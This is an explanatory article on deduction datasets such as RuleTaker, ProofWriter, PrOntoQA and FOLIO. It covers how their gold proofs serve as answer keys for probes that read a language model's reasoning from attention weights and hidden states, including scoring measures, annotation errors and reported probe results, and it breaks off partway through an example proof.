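# Deduction datasets with known proofs as tests of methods for reading a language model's reasoning

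## What is being compared when a model's internals are checked against a known proof?

A deduction dataset is a large collection of small logic puzzles written in English. Each puzzle gives a language model some facts and rules, and a statement to label true or false. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, one of the best known of these datasets. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) reworked and extended it, and PrOntoQA is a later, similar dataset. A program generates the puzzles from formal logic, so it can also record the steps that lead to each answer.

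Deduction datasets were originally built to test whether models can reason from stated rules. Because the datasets also record proof steps, some researchers now use them to test methods for reading a model's reasoning from the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of trusting what it writes. Researchers need to try these methods on cases where the right steps are already known, and a puzzle with a proof attached looks like such a case.

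Ordinary text does not come with a known proof. A word problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, has a worked solution but no graph of which steps depend on which. *H-Probes* (2026), which searches for tree structure inside language models, had to construct a graph of the steps. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) built its graphs from worked solutions. The model's own written explanation is a poor substitute because, as Zhong and colleagues note, it may be incomplete, composed after the fact or even strategic. Everyday inference also relies on unstated knowledge. Clark and colleagues contrast their RuleTaker puzzles with natural language inference, where the right conclusion is whatever a person would typically infer, using background knowledge. A RuleTaker puzzle states everything the answer depends on, and a formal reasoner can settle every question.

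### A small theory and its proof

The facts and rules of a puzzle make up its theory, and the statement to label is the query. A fact concerns one particular person or thing. A rule is an if-then statement, and it usually covers anyone who meets its condition. Here is a theory of five statements:

- S1: Erin is cold.
- S2: If someone is cold then they are rough.
- S3: If someone is rough then they are white.
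- S4: Bob is kind.
- S5: If someone is kind then they are green.
- Query: Erin is white.

S1, S2, S3 and the query come from a ProofWriter item that Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) reprint in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*. The full item has 17 statements, and S4 and S5 stand in for the 14 that its proof does not use.

In ProofWriter, a fact is true if the theory states it or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all true. S1 states that Erin is cold, which meets the condition of S2, so Erin is rough. That meets the condition of S3, so Erin is white, and the query is true. The proof does not use S4 and S5, which yield only that Bob is green. Unused statements like these are called distractors. The proof that the dataset provides for the puzzle is called the gold proof.

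The proof can be drawn as a tree with the query at its root. The application of S3 is directly below the root and takes two inputs, the rule S3 and the intermediate conclusion "Erin is rough". The application of S2 is below that conclusion and takes the rule S2 and the fact S1. The leaves are S1, S2 and S3. Proof depth is the number of rule applications on the longest chain from a leaf to the root, which is 2 here. The whole proof can contain more rule applications than that. If S3 also required Erin to be kind, and a separate rule established that from another fact, the proof would contain three rule applications and still have depth 2. A query that repeats a stated fact has depth 0. When a provable query has several proofs, Clark and colleagues label it with the depth of the shallowest.

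Researchers draw the graph differently. In *PROVER*, Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) leave out intermediate conclusions, so the Erin proof has only three nodes and two edges, S1→S2 and S2→S3. Tafjord and colleagues insert "Erin is rough" between the two rules and add the query after S3, which makes four edges. Zhong and colleagues also have four edges, but draw each from a premise to the conclusion it supports, so S1 and S2 both point to "Erin is rough", and that conclusion and S3 both point to the query. All three graphs are valid, but one missed edge is half the total in the first and a quarter in the others, so scores from differently drawn graphs are hard to compare.

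### What a probe reads

The language models are transformers, which receive text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the hidden state as a running sum. It starts as a representation of the token alone, and each layer adds to it. Part of what each layer adds comes from attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the computation at one token draws on another. Hidden states and attention weights together are the model's activations.

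A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations, while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest kind is linear. It takes a hidden state *h* and computes

ŷ = g(W*h* + b),

where training sets the numbers in W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction. To find out whether a model marks the statements a proof needs, the researcher runs it on thousands of puzzles and averages the hidden states over the tokens of each statement. Each average gets the label 1 if the gold proof uses the statement and 0 if not. The probe learns from some of the puzzles and faces the test on others. On the Erin puzzle a perfect probe would output 1 for S1, S2 and S3, and 0 for S4 and S5. Other probes take two statements at a time and predict whether an edge joins them.

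Attention weights can also serve as input, but a prompt of 100 tokens produces millions of them in LLaMA, the model Hou and colleagues study on ProofWriter. They keep only the weights that link the question to each statement, average over the attention heads within each layer, and drop the layers the model doesn't need.

An intermediate conclusion such as "Erin is rough" appears nowhere in the prompt, so it has no hidden states of its own. Zhong and colleagues therefore append each statement of the gold proof to the theory, one at a time, and read the hidden states over the appended words. Because the researcher supplies the pieces of the proof, the probe only has to arrange them, not pick them out from among distractors.

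### Scoring a recovered proof

Suppose a probe recovers the whole Erin proof but adds a stray fact about Bob. In the three-node drawing, the gold proof consists of the nodes S1, S2 and S3 and the edges S1→S2 and S2→S3. The probe returns all of these, plus the fact about Bob, S4, and the edge S4→S3.

Saha and colleagues use all-or-nothing measures. Node accuracy is the share of puzzles in which the predicted set of nodes equals the gold set. Edge accuracy is the same for edges, and proof accuracy is the share in which the whole graph matches. A fourth measure, full accuracy, also requires the right answer to the query. If a puzzle has several gold proofs, matching any one is enough.

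The alternative is to give partial credit. Precision is the share of predicted edges that are in the gold proof, recall is the share of gold edges that the probe found, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the flawed recovery, precision is 2/3 for edges and 3/4 for nodes, and recall is 1 for both. Hou and colleagues use a variant of F1, macro-F1, to score how well a probe identifies which statements matter. It averages the F1 for "used" statements with the F1 for "unused" ones, so a probe cannot score well if it does poorly on the rarer class.

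| Measure | Score of the flawed recovery |
|---|---|
| Node accuracy | 0 |
| Edge accuracy | 0 |
| Proof accuracy | 0 |
| Node F1 | 0.86 |
| Edge F1 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 over the five statements | 0.76 |

The same recovery can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 0.86, depending on the measure. A probe can also get a perfect node score while getting the order wrong. If it had returned exactly S1, S2 and S3 but attached S3 to S1 instead of S2, node accuracy would be 1 but edge F1 would be only 0.5.

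The two families of measures differ in practice. On queries of depth 5, the system of Saha and colleagues gets about six of seven edges right on average, but only 65% of its proofs match exactly. Together, these figures imply that its errors cluster in a minority of proofs. Since the average proof lacks about one edge and about a third of proofs account for all the missing edges, a failed proof must lack around three of its seven edges on average.

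A raw score also needs a floor to stand on, because guessing already earns something. Hou and colleagues run the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model, one that has learned nothing, and rescale:

(F1 − F1 on random copy) / (1 − F1 on random copy).

In one ProofWriter setting, with eight statements per puzzle, the probe reaches a macro-F1 of 73 out of 100. The random copy reaches 63, so the rescaled score is 27. A reader who sees only the 73 will think the probe found much more than a reader who sees only the 27.

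### The proof, the computation and the probe's output

Clark and colleagues trained a model that labels RuleTaker queries with about 99% accuracy, but they left open whether it was "reasoning". They claimed only that its inputs and outputs match those of a formal reasoner. Probing is an attempt to learn about the process that produces those outputs, and it helps to distinguish three objects when doing this.

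The gold proof is a fact about the theory and would hold even if no model had ever processed the puzzle. The model's computation is the series of operations, layer by layer, that turned the prompt into the label "true". The probe's output is a graph that a separate classifier produced from some of the model's activations. A recovery score measures how well this graph agrees with the gold proof. Researchers would like to make a claim about the computation, for instance that the model got from "Erin is cold" to "Erin is white" by way of "Erin is rough", but the score depends on the computation only through the activations the classifier uses.

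So a probe can score well even when the model computes its answer the wrong way. A model might label the query true because "Erin" and "white" both occur in the theory, while its hidden states happen to carry a trace that separates S1, S2 and S3 from the rest. The probe would pick up that trace and score perfectly. Barez and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may respond to something that is only correlated with the property of interest. A sufficiently flexible probe may even compute the property itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, attributes the problem to training the model and the probe in separate steps, with the model's original task playing no part once the activations have been extracted. The score would be the same even if later layers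 used none of the information the probe found.

A low score can be just as misleading. Hou and colleagues suggest that, in this puzzle, the model might first merge S2 and S3 into "if someone is cold then they are white" and then apply the merged rule to Erin. This deduction is valid but never passes through "Erin is rough", so a probe that looks for that intermediate conclusion may find nothing. The fault would then lie in the choice of proof used as the answer key. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, make the general point that the proof a generator builds into a puzzle is only one possible proof, and that the number of steps depends on which inference rules are allowed. The probe may also be too weak, since a linear classifier can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

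To get evidence about the model's computation, researchers have to interfere with it, for example by deleting from the activations whatever the probe relies on and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Reading a proof out and training a model to write one

A more direct way to get a proof from a model is to train it to produce one. PRover, the system of Saha and colleagues, does this with a design that resembles a probe. It averages a language model's representations over the tokens of each statement and feeds the average to a small classifier, which decides whether the statement belongs in the proof. A second classifier does the same for edges. But while a probe's training on gold proofs changes only the small classifier, PRover's also changes the underlying language model, whose representations shift to make the proofs easier to predict. A good score therefore shows that a model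 can learn to output proofs, but it is little evidence of how a model without that training arrives at its answers.

PRover's written proofs may not show how it arrives at its own answers either. At depth 5 the system answers 99.3% of queries correctly, although only 65% of its proofs are exactly right. A separate module produces the answer and does not take the finished proof as input. Tafjord and colleagues therefore called such proofs post hoc, with no guarantee that the answering module's output would be consistent with the steps shown. One version of their own system instead generates a single conclusion, adds it to the theory, and repeats the process until nothing new follows. On the Erin puzzle it would have to write out "Erin is rough" before it could use S3. The written steps therefore record how the system reached its answer from one pass to the next, but they don't show the activations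 that produce each conclusion within a pass.

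## What do RuleTaker, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and FOLIO contain?

In RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, the program that generates each puzzle also generates its proof. People wrote FOLIO's problems by hand, and the original paper describes no step-by-step proofs, so a researcher who wants to score a probe on FOLIO has to get the proofs elsewhere.

### RuleTaker

Clark and colleagues generate each puzzle in formal logic, then translate it into English. The generator draws a small vocabulary and uses it to build between 1 and 16 random facts and up to 9 random rules. Half of the puzzles are about people and their attributes ("Bob is big"), and the other half are about animals, which can also chase, eat or like each other. Half of the puzzles of each type allow negation ("not").

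Next, the program applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows, and it records every proof of every conclusion. One theory that Clark and colleagues print has these facts:

- Alan is blue, rough and young.
- Bob is big and round.
- Charlie is big, blue and green.
- Dave is green and rough.

It has four rules:

- Big people are rough.
- All rough people are green.
- If someone is round and big then they are blue.
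- If someone is young and round then they are kind.

The first pass adds that Bob and Charlie are rough, Bob is blue and Alan is green. The second pass adds that Bob is green, because he is now known to be rough. Then the process stops. Nobody is kind, because nobody is both young and round.

The program now picks its queries. "Bob is green" is true and has a proof of depth 2 (Bob is big, therefore rough, therefore green). Negating a proven conclusion gives a false query, such as "Bob is not green". The program also picks statements that have no proof, such as "Bob is kind", which count as false. It negates half of these to keep true and false answers in balance, so "Bob is not kind" would count as true.

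Clark and colleagues made five sets of 100,000 queries each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The generator produces random theories and discards those that don't reach the set's maximum depth, so the theory above, which only reaches depth 2, could not have entered the depth-3 set. Because of this selection, the sets differ in more than the depth of their queries. In the corrected versions that Tafjord and colleagues later released, a theory implies 1.0 new facts on average in the depth-0 set and 9.8 in the depth-5 set.

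The translation into English uses three sentence patterns for rules, all in the example: "If … then …", "All … people are …" and the same without "All". To get more natural wording, Clark and colleagues also made ParaRules, which has about 40,000 queries on 2,000 theories. They asked crowdworkers to creatively rephrase either the facts about one person or a single rule. One wrote, "Alan, who is round, red, kind, and also green, tends to be rather blue." Others wrote that a kind person "will certainly be young" and that young, kind people "have a habit of being nice". Together, these sentences imply that Alan is nice.

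The proof has the same form as before, but a sentence at one of its leaves can now state several facts. The sentence about Alan states five and the proof needs only one, so a probe that averages hidden states over the whole sentence can't show which fact the model used. The rewording also made the logic less strict. One worker wrote that Charlie "has green teeth", but the underlying logic still treats Charlie as green, an inference that Clark and colleagues concede is, strictly speaking, unjustified.

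Birds-Electricity, the last part of RuleTaker, consists of small rule sets that people wrote by hand. "Birds" is a classic logic puzzle about which birds can fly, in two wordings with 40 queries each. The four "Electricity" sets describe simple circuits. In one of them, the circuit has a light bulb and a switch that is on, so the circuit is complete, a current runs through it, and the bulb glows. All 5,270 queries are for testing. The largest Electricity set has twelve rules and supplies 4,224 of the queries, so an average over all queries mostly reflects performance on that set.

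### ProofWriter and the two meanings of "false"

ProofWriter began as a repair of RuleTaker. Tafjord and colleagues found that some of the theories with negation broke the rules of Datalog, the logic that determines which conclusions are correct. There were three faults:

- Some theories stated negative facts such as "Bob is not red". These are redundant if anything unprovable already counts as false.
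- Some rules had a condition like "If someone is not blue", followed by a conclusion about Bob. Whether such a rule applies depends on who else exists in the puzzle.
- A bug let through a few theories whose negations run in a circle. If people who are not kind are rough, and people who are not rough are kind, then Bob could be either one, and the theory doesn't settle which.

Tafjord and colleagues generated new theories without these faults, but the original data remained in use for comparison. The proof scores for PRover, Saha and colleagues' proof-writing system, come from the original data.

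The larger change was a second set of labels. RuleTaker makes the closed-world assumption, under which a statement is false if nothing in the theory proves it. ProofWriter has a closed-world version, but it also has an open-world version, in which a statement that the theory neither proves nor disproves is unknown. The difference is easiest to see in an example. These are the eight statements that Tafjord and colleagues print from one ProofWriter theory, with new labels:

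- F1: Erin is young.
- F2: Charlie is big.
- F3: Charlie is blue.
- F4: Dave is white.
- R1: If someone is blue then they are kind.
- R2: Kind people are young.
- R3: If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
- R4: If someone is young and not kind then they are big.

The query in the paper is "Charlie is quiet". Charlie is blue, so R1 makes him kind and R2 makes him young. He is also big, so R3 makes him quiet. The proof has depth 3. ProofWriter stores it as a line of text, which with these labels reads:

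`# R3%conc1 & F2 # R2%conc2 # R1%conc3 F3`

The line starts from the query and works back to the facts. In it, # means "follows from", % attaches a conclusion to the rule that produced it, and & joins the two inputs that R3 needs. A list after the line gives the text of the conclusions (conc1 is "Charlie is quiet").

Treating the eight statements as the whole theory, the two assumptions give these labels:

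| Query | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie is quiet | True, with the proof above | True, with the proof above |
| Charlie is not quiet | False, with the proof above | False, with the proof above |
| Dave is quiet | False, no proof | Unknown, no proof |
| Dave is not quiet | True, no proof | Unknown, no proof |
| Erin is quiet | True, with a proof of depth 2 | Unknown, no proof |

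"Charlie is not quiet" and "Dave is quiet" are both false in the closed world. The theory proves that Charlie is quiet, and that proof serves as the gold proof that the first statement is false. The theory doesn't prove whether Dave is quiet, so showing that the second statement is false means checking that no chain of rules makes him quiet. R3 would make him quiet only if he were young and big, but R2 makes only kind people young, R1 makes only blue people kind, and the only fact given about Dave is that he is white. This argument is sound, but ProofWriter doesn't record it and gives "None" in place of a gold proof.

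In the closed-world depth-5 test set, about 8,000 of the 20,000 queries have no proof. A researcher who scores a probe against gold proofs has to leave these queries out or decide how to score a correct empty answer. RuleTaker assigns them a depth based on the failed search for a proof, while Tafjord and colleagues mark their depth as "N/A" in their own versions. Papers that report "accuracy at depth 3" may therefore differ in whether they include unprovable queries.

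The proof for Erin uses R4, which applies to anyone who is young and not kind. Nothing proves that Erin is kind, so in the closed world she counts as not kind. Logicians call this negation as failure. R4 then makes her big, and R3 makes her quiet. The gold proof contains "Erin is not kind" as a leaf, although the theory doesn't state it. Adding a ninth statement, "Erin is blue", would make her kind, so R4 would no longer apply and the query would become false.

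This means that a gold proof can omit statements the model needs. To establish that Erin is not kind under the closed-world assumption, a reader has to check that R1 doesn't apply to her. The gold proof doesn't contain R1, so R1 counts as a distractor. A probe that found the model relying on R1 would lose points, even though the model had reasoned correctly. The open-world version avoids this problem because R4 applies there only if "Erin is not kind" is stated in the theory or can be proved from it. That makes the open-world version the better choice for scoring probes, at least on theories with negation.

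Closed-world labels can also conflict with how people ordinarily read English. Clark and colleagues give the example of a car that doesn't work if it has no gas. If that rule is the whole theory, their model concludes that the car is not working, since nothing proves that it has gas. A language model trained on ordinary text might reasonably answer that there isn't enough information.

ProofWriter lists all proofs of each query, and some queries in the depth-5 set have more than 3,000. It also includes proofs of conclusions that are not among the queries, some of them up to depth 10. The depth-5 set has roughly 5,000 theories with about 20 queries each, so most of its 100,000 queries share their facts and rules with others.

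### PrOntoQA

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA to grade the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This required sentences simple enough for a program to turn back into logic. PrOntoQA's generator first builds a proof of a given length and then writes a query to fit it, instead of searching random theories for deep conclusions as RuleTaker does.

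The program starts with an ontology, which here is a chain of 3 to 10 categories, each contained in the next, such as cats, carnivores and mammals. A category can also have a property, such as being warm-blooded. The program then picks a random category, places a named individual in it, and moves up the chain one inference at a time until the proof has the required length. Finally, it uses a simple grammar to turn the chain into the theory and the proof into the query and a written solution.

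In Saparov and He's example, the theory includes "Each cat is a carnivore", "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" and "Fae is a cat". Five more sentences say that carnivores are mammals and continue up to animals, which are multicellular. The query, "Fae is not herbivorous", is true because Fae is a cat and therefore a carnivore, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The proof uses only three of the eight sentences. Saparov and He also add distractor sentences to stop a model from guessing the answer without reasoning.

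Every inference uses modus ponens. For example, "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" imply that Fae is a carnivore. A false query is the negation of a proven conclusion, such as "Fae is herbivorous". Every query therefore has a proof, so there are no cases like Dave's, and the labels are the same in a closed or an open world.

PrOntoQA is a program with adjustable settings, so it has no fixed size. Saparov and He generated 400 examples for each experiment and varied the number of steps, or hops (1, 3 or 5), the order of the sentences, and the puzzle's relation to the real world. The sentences run either up the chain, in the same order as the proof, or down the chain, in the reverse order. A "true" ontology contains facts that hold in reality. A "false" one links real words at random, which can produce statements such as "All mammals are cats". A "fictional" one uses invented words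 such as "wumpus".

The choice of ontology affects whether a proof can be read from a model's activations. Saparov and He tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. It did much better with true ontologies, and its accuracy didn't drop between 3 and 5 hops. They attributed this to the model skipping steps by using what it already knew about the world. A model that knows cats don't eat plants can answer the query about Fae without reading the theory, and then there may be no proof in its activations to find. Models have no such knowledge of wumpuses, and InstructGPT's accuracy fell to chance on 5-hop fictional puzzles with the sentences in reverse order. A probe is therefore best tested on puzzles that the model can solve, but not from memory.

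Modus ponens alone covers little of deductive logic. In 2023, Saparov and other colleagues released a successor to PrOntoQA called PrOntoQA-OOD. According to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), which uses it for testing, it adds a complete set of deduction rules and compositional proofs, which combine several of them. One addition is proof by contradiction. To prove that Fae is not a reptile, for instance, one can assume that she is, derive a contradiction, and reject the assumption. The assumption is part of the proof, but it is neither in the theory nor a conclusion from it. A diagram of only premises, rules and conclusions would leave it out, so the answer key for a probe of such proofs would need to include assumptions too.

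### FOLIO

The sentences in RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA don't sound like natural English, so Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had people write the problems in *FOLIO*. The writers were students and researchers who had studied first-order logic, a formal language that can express "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if". They also wrote a logical formula for each sentence. The work took 980 hours and produced 487 sets of premises, with 1,430 conclusions to judge from them (the paper's tables give 1,435). FOLIO's vocabulary has 4,351 words, compared with 101 for RuleTaker.

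FOLIO has two parts. For the first, WikiLogic, the writers opened random Wikipedia pages for inspiration and wrote a short set of premises and conclusions from scratch. For the second, HybLogic, a program first chained together several syllogisms, which are arguments of the form "All M are P, all S are M, so all S are P". The writers then replaced the letters with real things and put the result into natural English. Almost half of FOLIO's conclusions come from HybLogic, so templates determine their logic, though not their wording.

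Reviewers then checked the sentences and formulas. They rewrote 39.2% of the stories because of factual errors or bias. They also added common-sense premises that the writers had left out, for instance that if place A is in place B, and B is in place C, then A is in C.

A HybLogic problem about an employee called James shows how the reasoning differs from RuleTaker's. Slightly shortened, its premises are:

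- P1: Some employees who are good at time management don't exercise every week.
- P2: All employees who are good at time management are efficient.
- P3: All efficient employees perform better than others.
- P4: All employees who perform better than others have more chances of promotion.
- P5: James does not have more chances of promotion.

The query "James exercises every week and is good at time management" is false. The proof applies the rules in reverse, inferring that a rule's condition is false because its conclusion is false. James lacks the chances of promotion, so by P4 he doesn't perform better than others. By P3 he is therefore not efficient, and by P2 he is not good at time management. None of the RuleTaker or PrOntoQA puzzles described above needs this kind of step. A second query, "James exercises every week", is unknown, since FOLIO uses open-world labels.

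FOLIO does not include the proof in the last paragraph. Han and colleagues had annotators write premises, conclusions, formulas and labels, then ran the formulas through an inference engine, a program that works out whether a conclusion follows. The engine returns only "true", "false" or "unknown". Saparov and He also list FOLIO as a dataset without easily parseable proofs.

An appendix to the FOLIO paper explains the answer about James in a few sentences. The explanation cites P1 as one of the reasons James is not good at time management, but P2 to P5 are enough, so using it as the answer key for a probe would include one premise too many. The argument also depends on James being an employee, which is not among the premises.

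FOLIO's "reasoning depth" also differs from proof depth. Han and colleagues count the premises that a conclusion needs, usually one to five in WikiLogic and five to eight in HybLogic. The proof about James needs four premises but has a depth of only 3. The FOLIO paper therefore compares two different quantities when it says that 28.7% of its examples need a depth of five or more and that earlier datasets stopped at five.

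### Errors in FOLIO's formulas and in the proofs added later

One could still get proofs for FOLIO by giving its formulas to a theorem prover, but this only works if the formulas mean the same as the sentences, and often they don't. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) lists some of the mistakes, such as a formula for "Each building is tall" that means every building is not tall. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers check FOLIO's validation split, the part that researchers use to compare systems during development. Of its 275 entries, 117 (42.5%) had a wrong formula. In 29 of these, the notation was faulty, with a missing bracket or a misspelt symbol. The other 88 were well-formed but had a different meaning from the English sentence. The reviewers also found 49 entries whose English was ambiguous.

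They also corrected 17 of the true, false and unknown labels. Brunello and colleagues give this as 8.4%, which matches the split's 203 conclusions, not its 275 entries. The labels are therefore much more reliable than the formulas, and errors are less of a problem for a researcher who uses only FOLIO's text and labels than for one who derives proofs from its formulas.

*P-FOLIO* (2024) took the other route and had people write the proofs. Each is a list of steps in plain English. A step states a conclusion, cites the premises or earlier steps that it relies on, and names the inference rule. The citations amount to the edges of a proof graph, which is exactly what a probe needs as its answer key. One problem says that LG34 is a monitor in a lab (premise 5), that all the lab's monitors are cheaper than their original prices (premise 2), and that all such monitors have a resolution of 1080p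 (premise 3). The query is that LG34 does not have this resolution. The proof has two steps:

- D1, from premises 5 and 2: LG34 is cheaper than its original price.
- D2, from D1 and premise 3: LG34 has a resolution of 1080p.

The query is therefore false. The steps come without formulas, so checking them automatically requires translating them first. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, translated the steps with o3-mini, an OpenAI model, then used Z3, a standard logic solver, to test whether each step follows from what it cites.

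Only 871 of the dataset's 1,434 problems have a written proof, and all but three of those are labelled true or false. As in ProofWriter, most undecided queries have no proof. After removing problems with unusable formulas, Ansari and Liza had 386 proofs left to check. In 202 of these (52.3%), every translated step followed from what it cited and the proof reached the right result.

Most of the steps that failed made correct claims but had wrong or incomplete citations, so this result doesn't mean that people reason badly half the time. Z3 could test 1,305 individual steps, and 230 failed, but 191 of the 230 did follow when Z3 could use all the premises of the problem. For example, one problem asks whether some German politician sat in both the Prussian parliament and the Reichstag. The written proof cites the premise about Heinrich Schmidt's seats but leaves out the one that says he was a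 German politician. Ansari and Liza checked the remaining 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to o3-mini's translation and 7 to FOLIO's own annotations.

If a proof step doesn't cite a premise it uses, the answer key for a probe is missing an edge. The 191 steps are about one in seven of those that Z3 tested. If a probe correctly found that the model had combined both premises about Schmidt, that finding would be counted as an error and lower the probe's precision. The 202 proofs that passed are a safer answer key, but they still depend on the translations. When Ansari and Liza checked 50 of the steps that had passed, 4 of the translations didn't match the English.

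It is less clear how often FOLIO's formulas fail to support its labels. Brunello and colleagues got a different label from Z3 in 18% of cases, while Ansari and Liza found failures in 354 of 763 problems, or 46%. Part of the gap is probably because Ansari and Liza left out problems labelled "unknown". A broken formula tends to break the chain of reasoning, so Z3 finds that nothing follows, which looks like agreement when the published label is "unknown". However, these problems make up only about a quarter of FOLIO's test set, too few to explain the whole gap. Ansari and Liza could not explain 146 of their 354 failures, so some may come from their own processing.

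### The datasets side by side

The shares of natural text below count anything that people worded themselves, including the ParaRules paraphrases.

| Dataset | Size | Logic | Proof annotation | Depth | Language | Share of natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 500,000 queries in the five main sets, about 40,000 in ParaRules, 5,270 in Birds-Electricity | Facts and if-then rules, closed world | All proofs of each provable fact | 0 to 5 | Templates, 101 words | None in the main sets, about 8% overall |
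| ProofWriter | About the same, in a closed-world and an open-world version | As RuleTaker, plus "unknown" in the open world | All proofs, with intermediate conclusions; "None" if nothing proves the query | 0 to 5 for queries, up to 10 for other conclusions | As RuleTaker | As RuleTaker |
| PrOntoQA | No fixed size; 400 examples per experiment | Modus ponens only | One proof per query | 1, 3 or 5 hops | Simple grammar, real or invented nouns | None |
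| FOLIO | 1,430 queries on 487 theories | First-order logic, open world | None | 1 to 8 premises (not proof depth) | Human-written, 4,351 words | All, but almost half follows a logical template |
| P-FOLIO | Proofs for 871 FOLIO problems | As FOLIO | One human-written proof per problem, with citations | About 4 steps per proof, in the 386 that Ansari and Liza checked | As FOLIO | All |

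## What have probes recovered from attention and hidden states?

Researchers have used ProofWriter's gold proofs to test two ways of reading a language model. In 2023, Hou and colleagues tried to recover one-step proofs from LLaMA's attention weights. In 2026, Zhong and colleagues used newer models' hidden states to order the conclusions of longer proofs, in a paper first released that January as *From Chains to DAGs*. Both methods did better than their baselines. The attention probe was far better at distinguishing the parts of a proof than at finding them in a long theory. The hidden-state probe was not tested on finding them, because it received only statements from the gold proof.

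### Finding a one-step proof in attention weights

Hou and colleagues wanted to know whether models answer reasoning questions from memory or work through the steps internally. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, in two forms. The first was given four solved puzzles at the start of its prompt, with no other preparation. Its accuracy on queries of depth 0 depended heavily on the number of examples. It was 82% with four, but only 54% with eight and at chance with none. For the second form, they trained the model's attention parameters on ProofWriter, which raised its accuracy to 100%.

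They removed puzzles with several gold proofs. They also removed every proof deeper than one step, to rule out cases where the model merges two rules first. About 70% of the data remained, and they drew 1,024 test puzzles at random from it. A cut-down version of the Erin puzzle has the right form:

- S1: Erin is cold.
- S2: If someone is cold then they are rough.
- S4: Bob is kind.
- S5: If someone is kind then they are green.
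- Query: Erin is rough.

In the selection task, the probe has to pick S1 and S2 over S4 and S5. In the height task, it has to place S1 at the bottom of the tree (height 0) and S2 above it (height 1).

Hou and colleagues reduce the query's attention to S1 to one number per layer. They average over the layer's attention heads and then over the tokens of S1, which gives one number for how strongly each query token attends to S1, and they keep the largest. (Their printed formula takes the maximum over both the statement's tokens and the query's, but they explain in a footnote that they average over the statement's tokens because a maximum can't distinguish statements that share many words.)

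The search for layers whose attention the model doesn't need starts at the top. Attention is switched off one layer at a time and left off if accuracy barely changes. Removing attention from the top 13 of the four-example model's 32 layers lowers accuracy by about 2%. This leaves 19 layers, so S1 is a list of 19 numbers. The trained model needs attention in only 14 layers.

The probe is a k-nearest-neighbours classifier. To label S1, it finds the training statements with the most similar numbers and copies the label that most of them have. It has no weights to train, which limits how much of the task it can learn. Hou and colleagues run it once on all the statements for selection, and again on only the statements in the gold proof for height, so mistakes in selection don't affect the height score.

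With four statements in the theory, selection reaches a macro-F1 of 79.24. The same procedure on a copy of LLaMA with random weights reaches 62.38, so the rescaled score is

(79.24 − 62.38) / (100 − 62.38) = 16.86 / 37.62 ≈ 44.8%.

The probe closes a little under half the gap between the untrained copy's score of 62 and a perfect score. The 62 is surprisingly high, because tossing a coin for each statement would score about 50 if the proof uses two of the four. A network with random weights can't reason, so the other 12 points have to come from some feature of the text that affects even random attention, perhaps the length or position of a sentence.

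These are some of the results for the four-example model on one-step proofs, with the score of the untrained copy in brackets:

| Statements in the theory | Model's accuracy | Selection F1 | Selection, rescaled | Height F1 | Height, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1% | 79.2 (62.4) | 44.8 | 96.5 (47.4) | 93.3 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 73.4 (63.3) | 27.4 | 92.6 (54.7) | 83.8 |
| 16 | 89.6% | 58.4 (49.8) | 17.2 | 87.7 (44.4) | 77.9 |
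| 24 | 86.1% | 53.3 (48.4) | 9.4 | 90.5 (51.8) | 80.3 |

The selection score falls steeply as the theory grows, although the model still answers 86% of queries correctly with 24 statements. At that size, the condensed attention hardly shows which statements the model relied on. Averaging over heads may be one reason. If a single head selects the statements, the other heads in the layer dilute its signal, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that heads can have different functions.

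The height scores look much better, but the task is also much easier than "recovering the reasoning tree" sounds. In a one-step proof, height 0 is always a fact and height 1 is always a rule, so a probe that recognised only the form of the sentence would do just as well. When the theory contains only one fact and one rule, even the untrained copy assigns the heights perfectly. The rescaled score is then zero divided by zero, but Hou and colleagues list it as 100.

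Training on ProofWriter raised both scores for one-step proofs. With 24 statements, for example, selection rose from 9.4 to 17.3 and height from 80.3 to 94.4. But at depth 0, where the proof is a single statement that settles the query, attention became a worse guide to the gold proof after training. The selection score fell from 57.2 to 49.1, even though accuracy rose from 82% to 100%. Hou and colleagues take the increases as a sign that training makes the model follow the gold tree more closely, but their claim that the trained model always has the higher score does not hold for selection at depth 0.

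### Putting the steps of a longer proof in order

A one-step proof has no intermediate conclusions, which are the most interesting thing to look for inside a model. Zhong and colleagues therefore used ProofWriter puzzles with longer proofs. One of their examples has 23 statements and the query "Fiona is nice". The proof starts from the fact that Fiona is cold and needs five steps:

1. Cold people are green, so Fiona is green.
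2. Green people are young, so she is young.
3. People who are green and young are smart, so she is smart.
4. Smart people are red, so she is red.
5. People who are green and red are nice, so she is nice.

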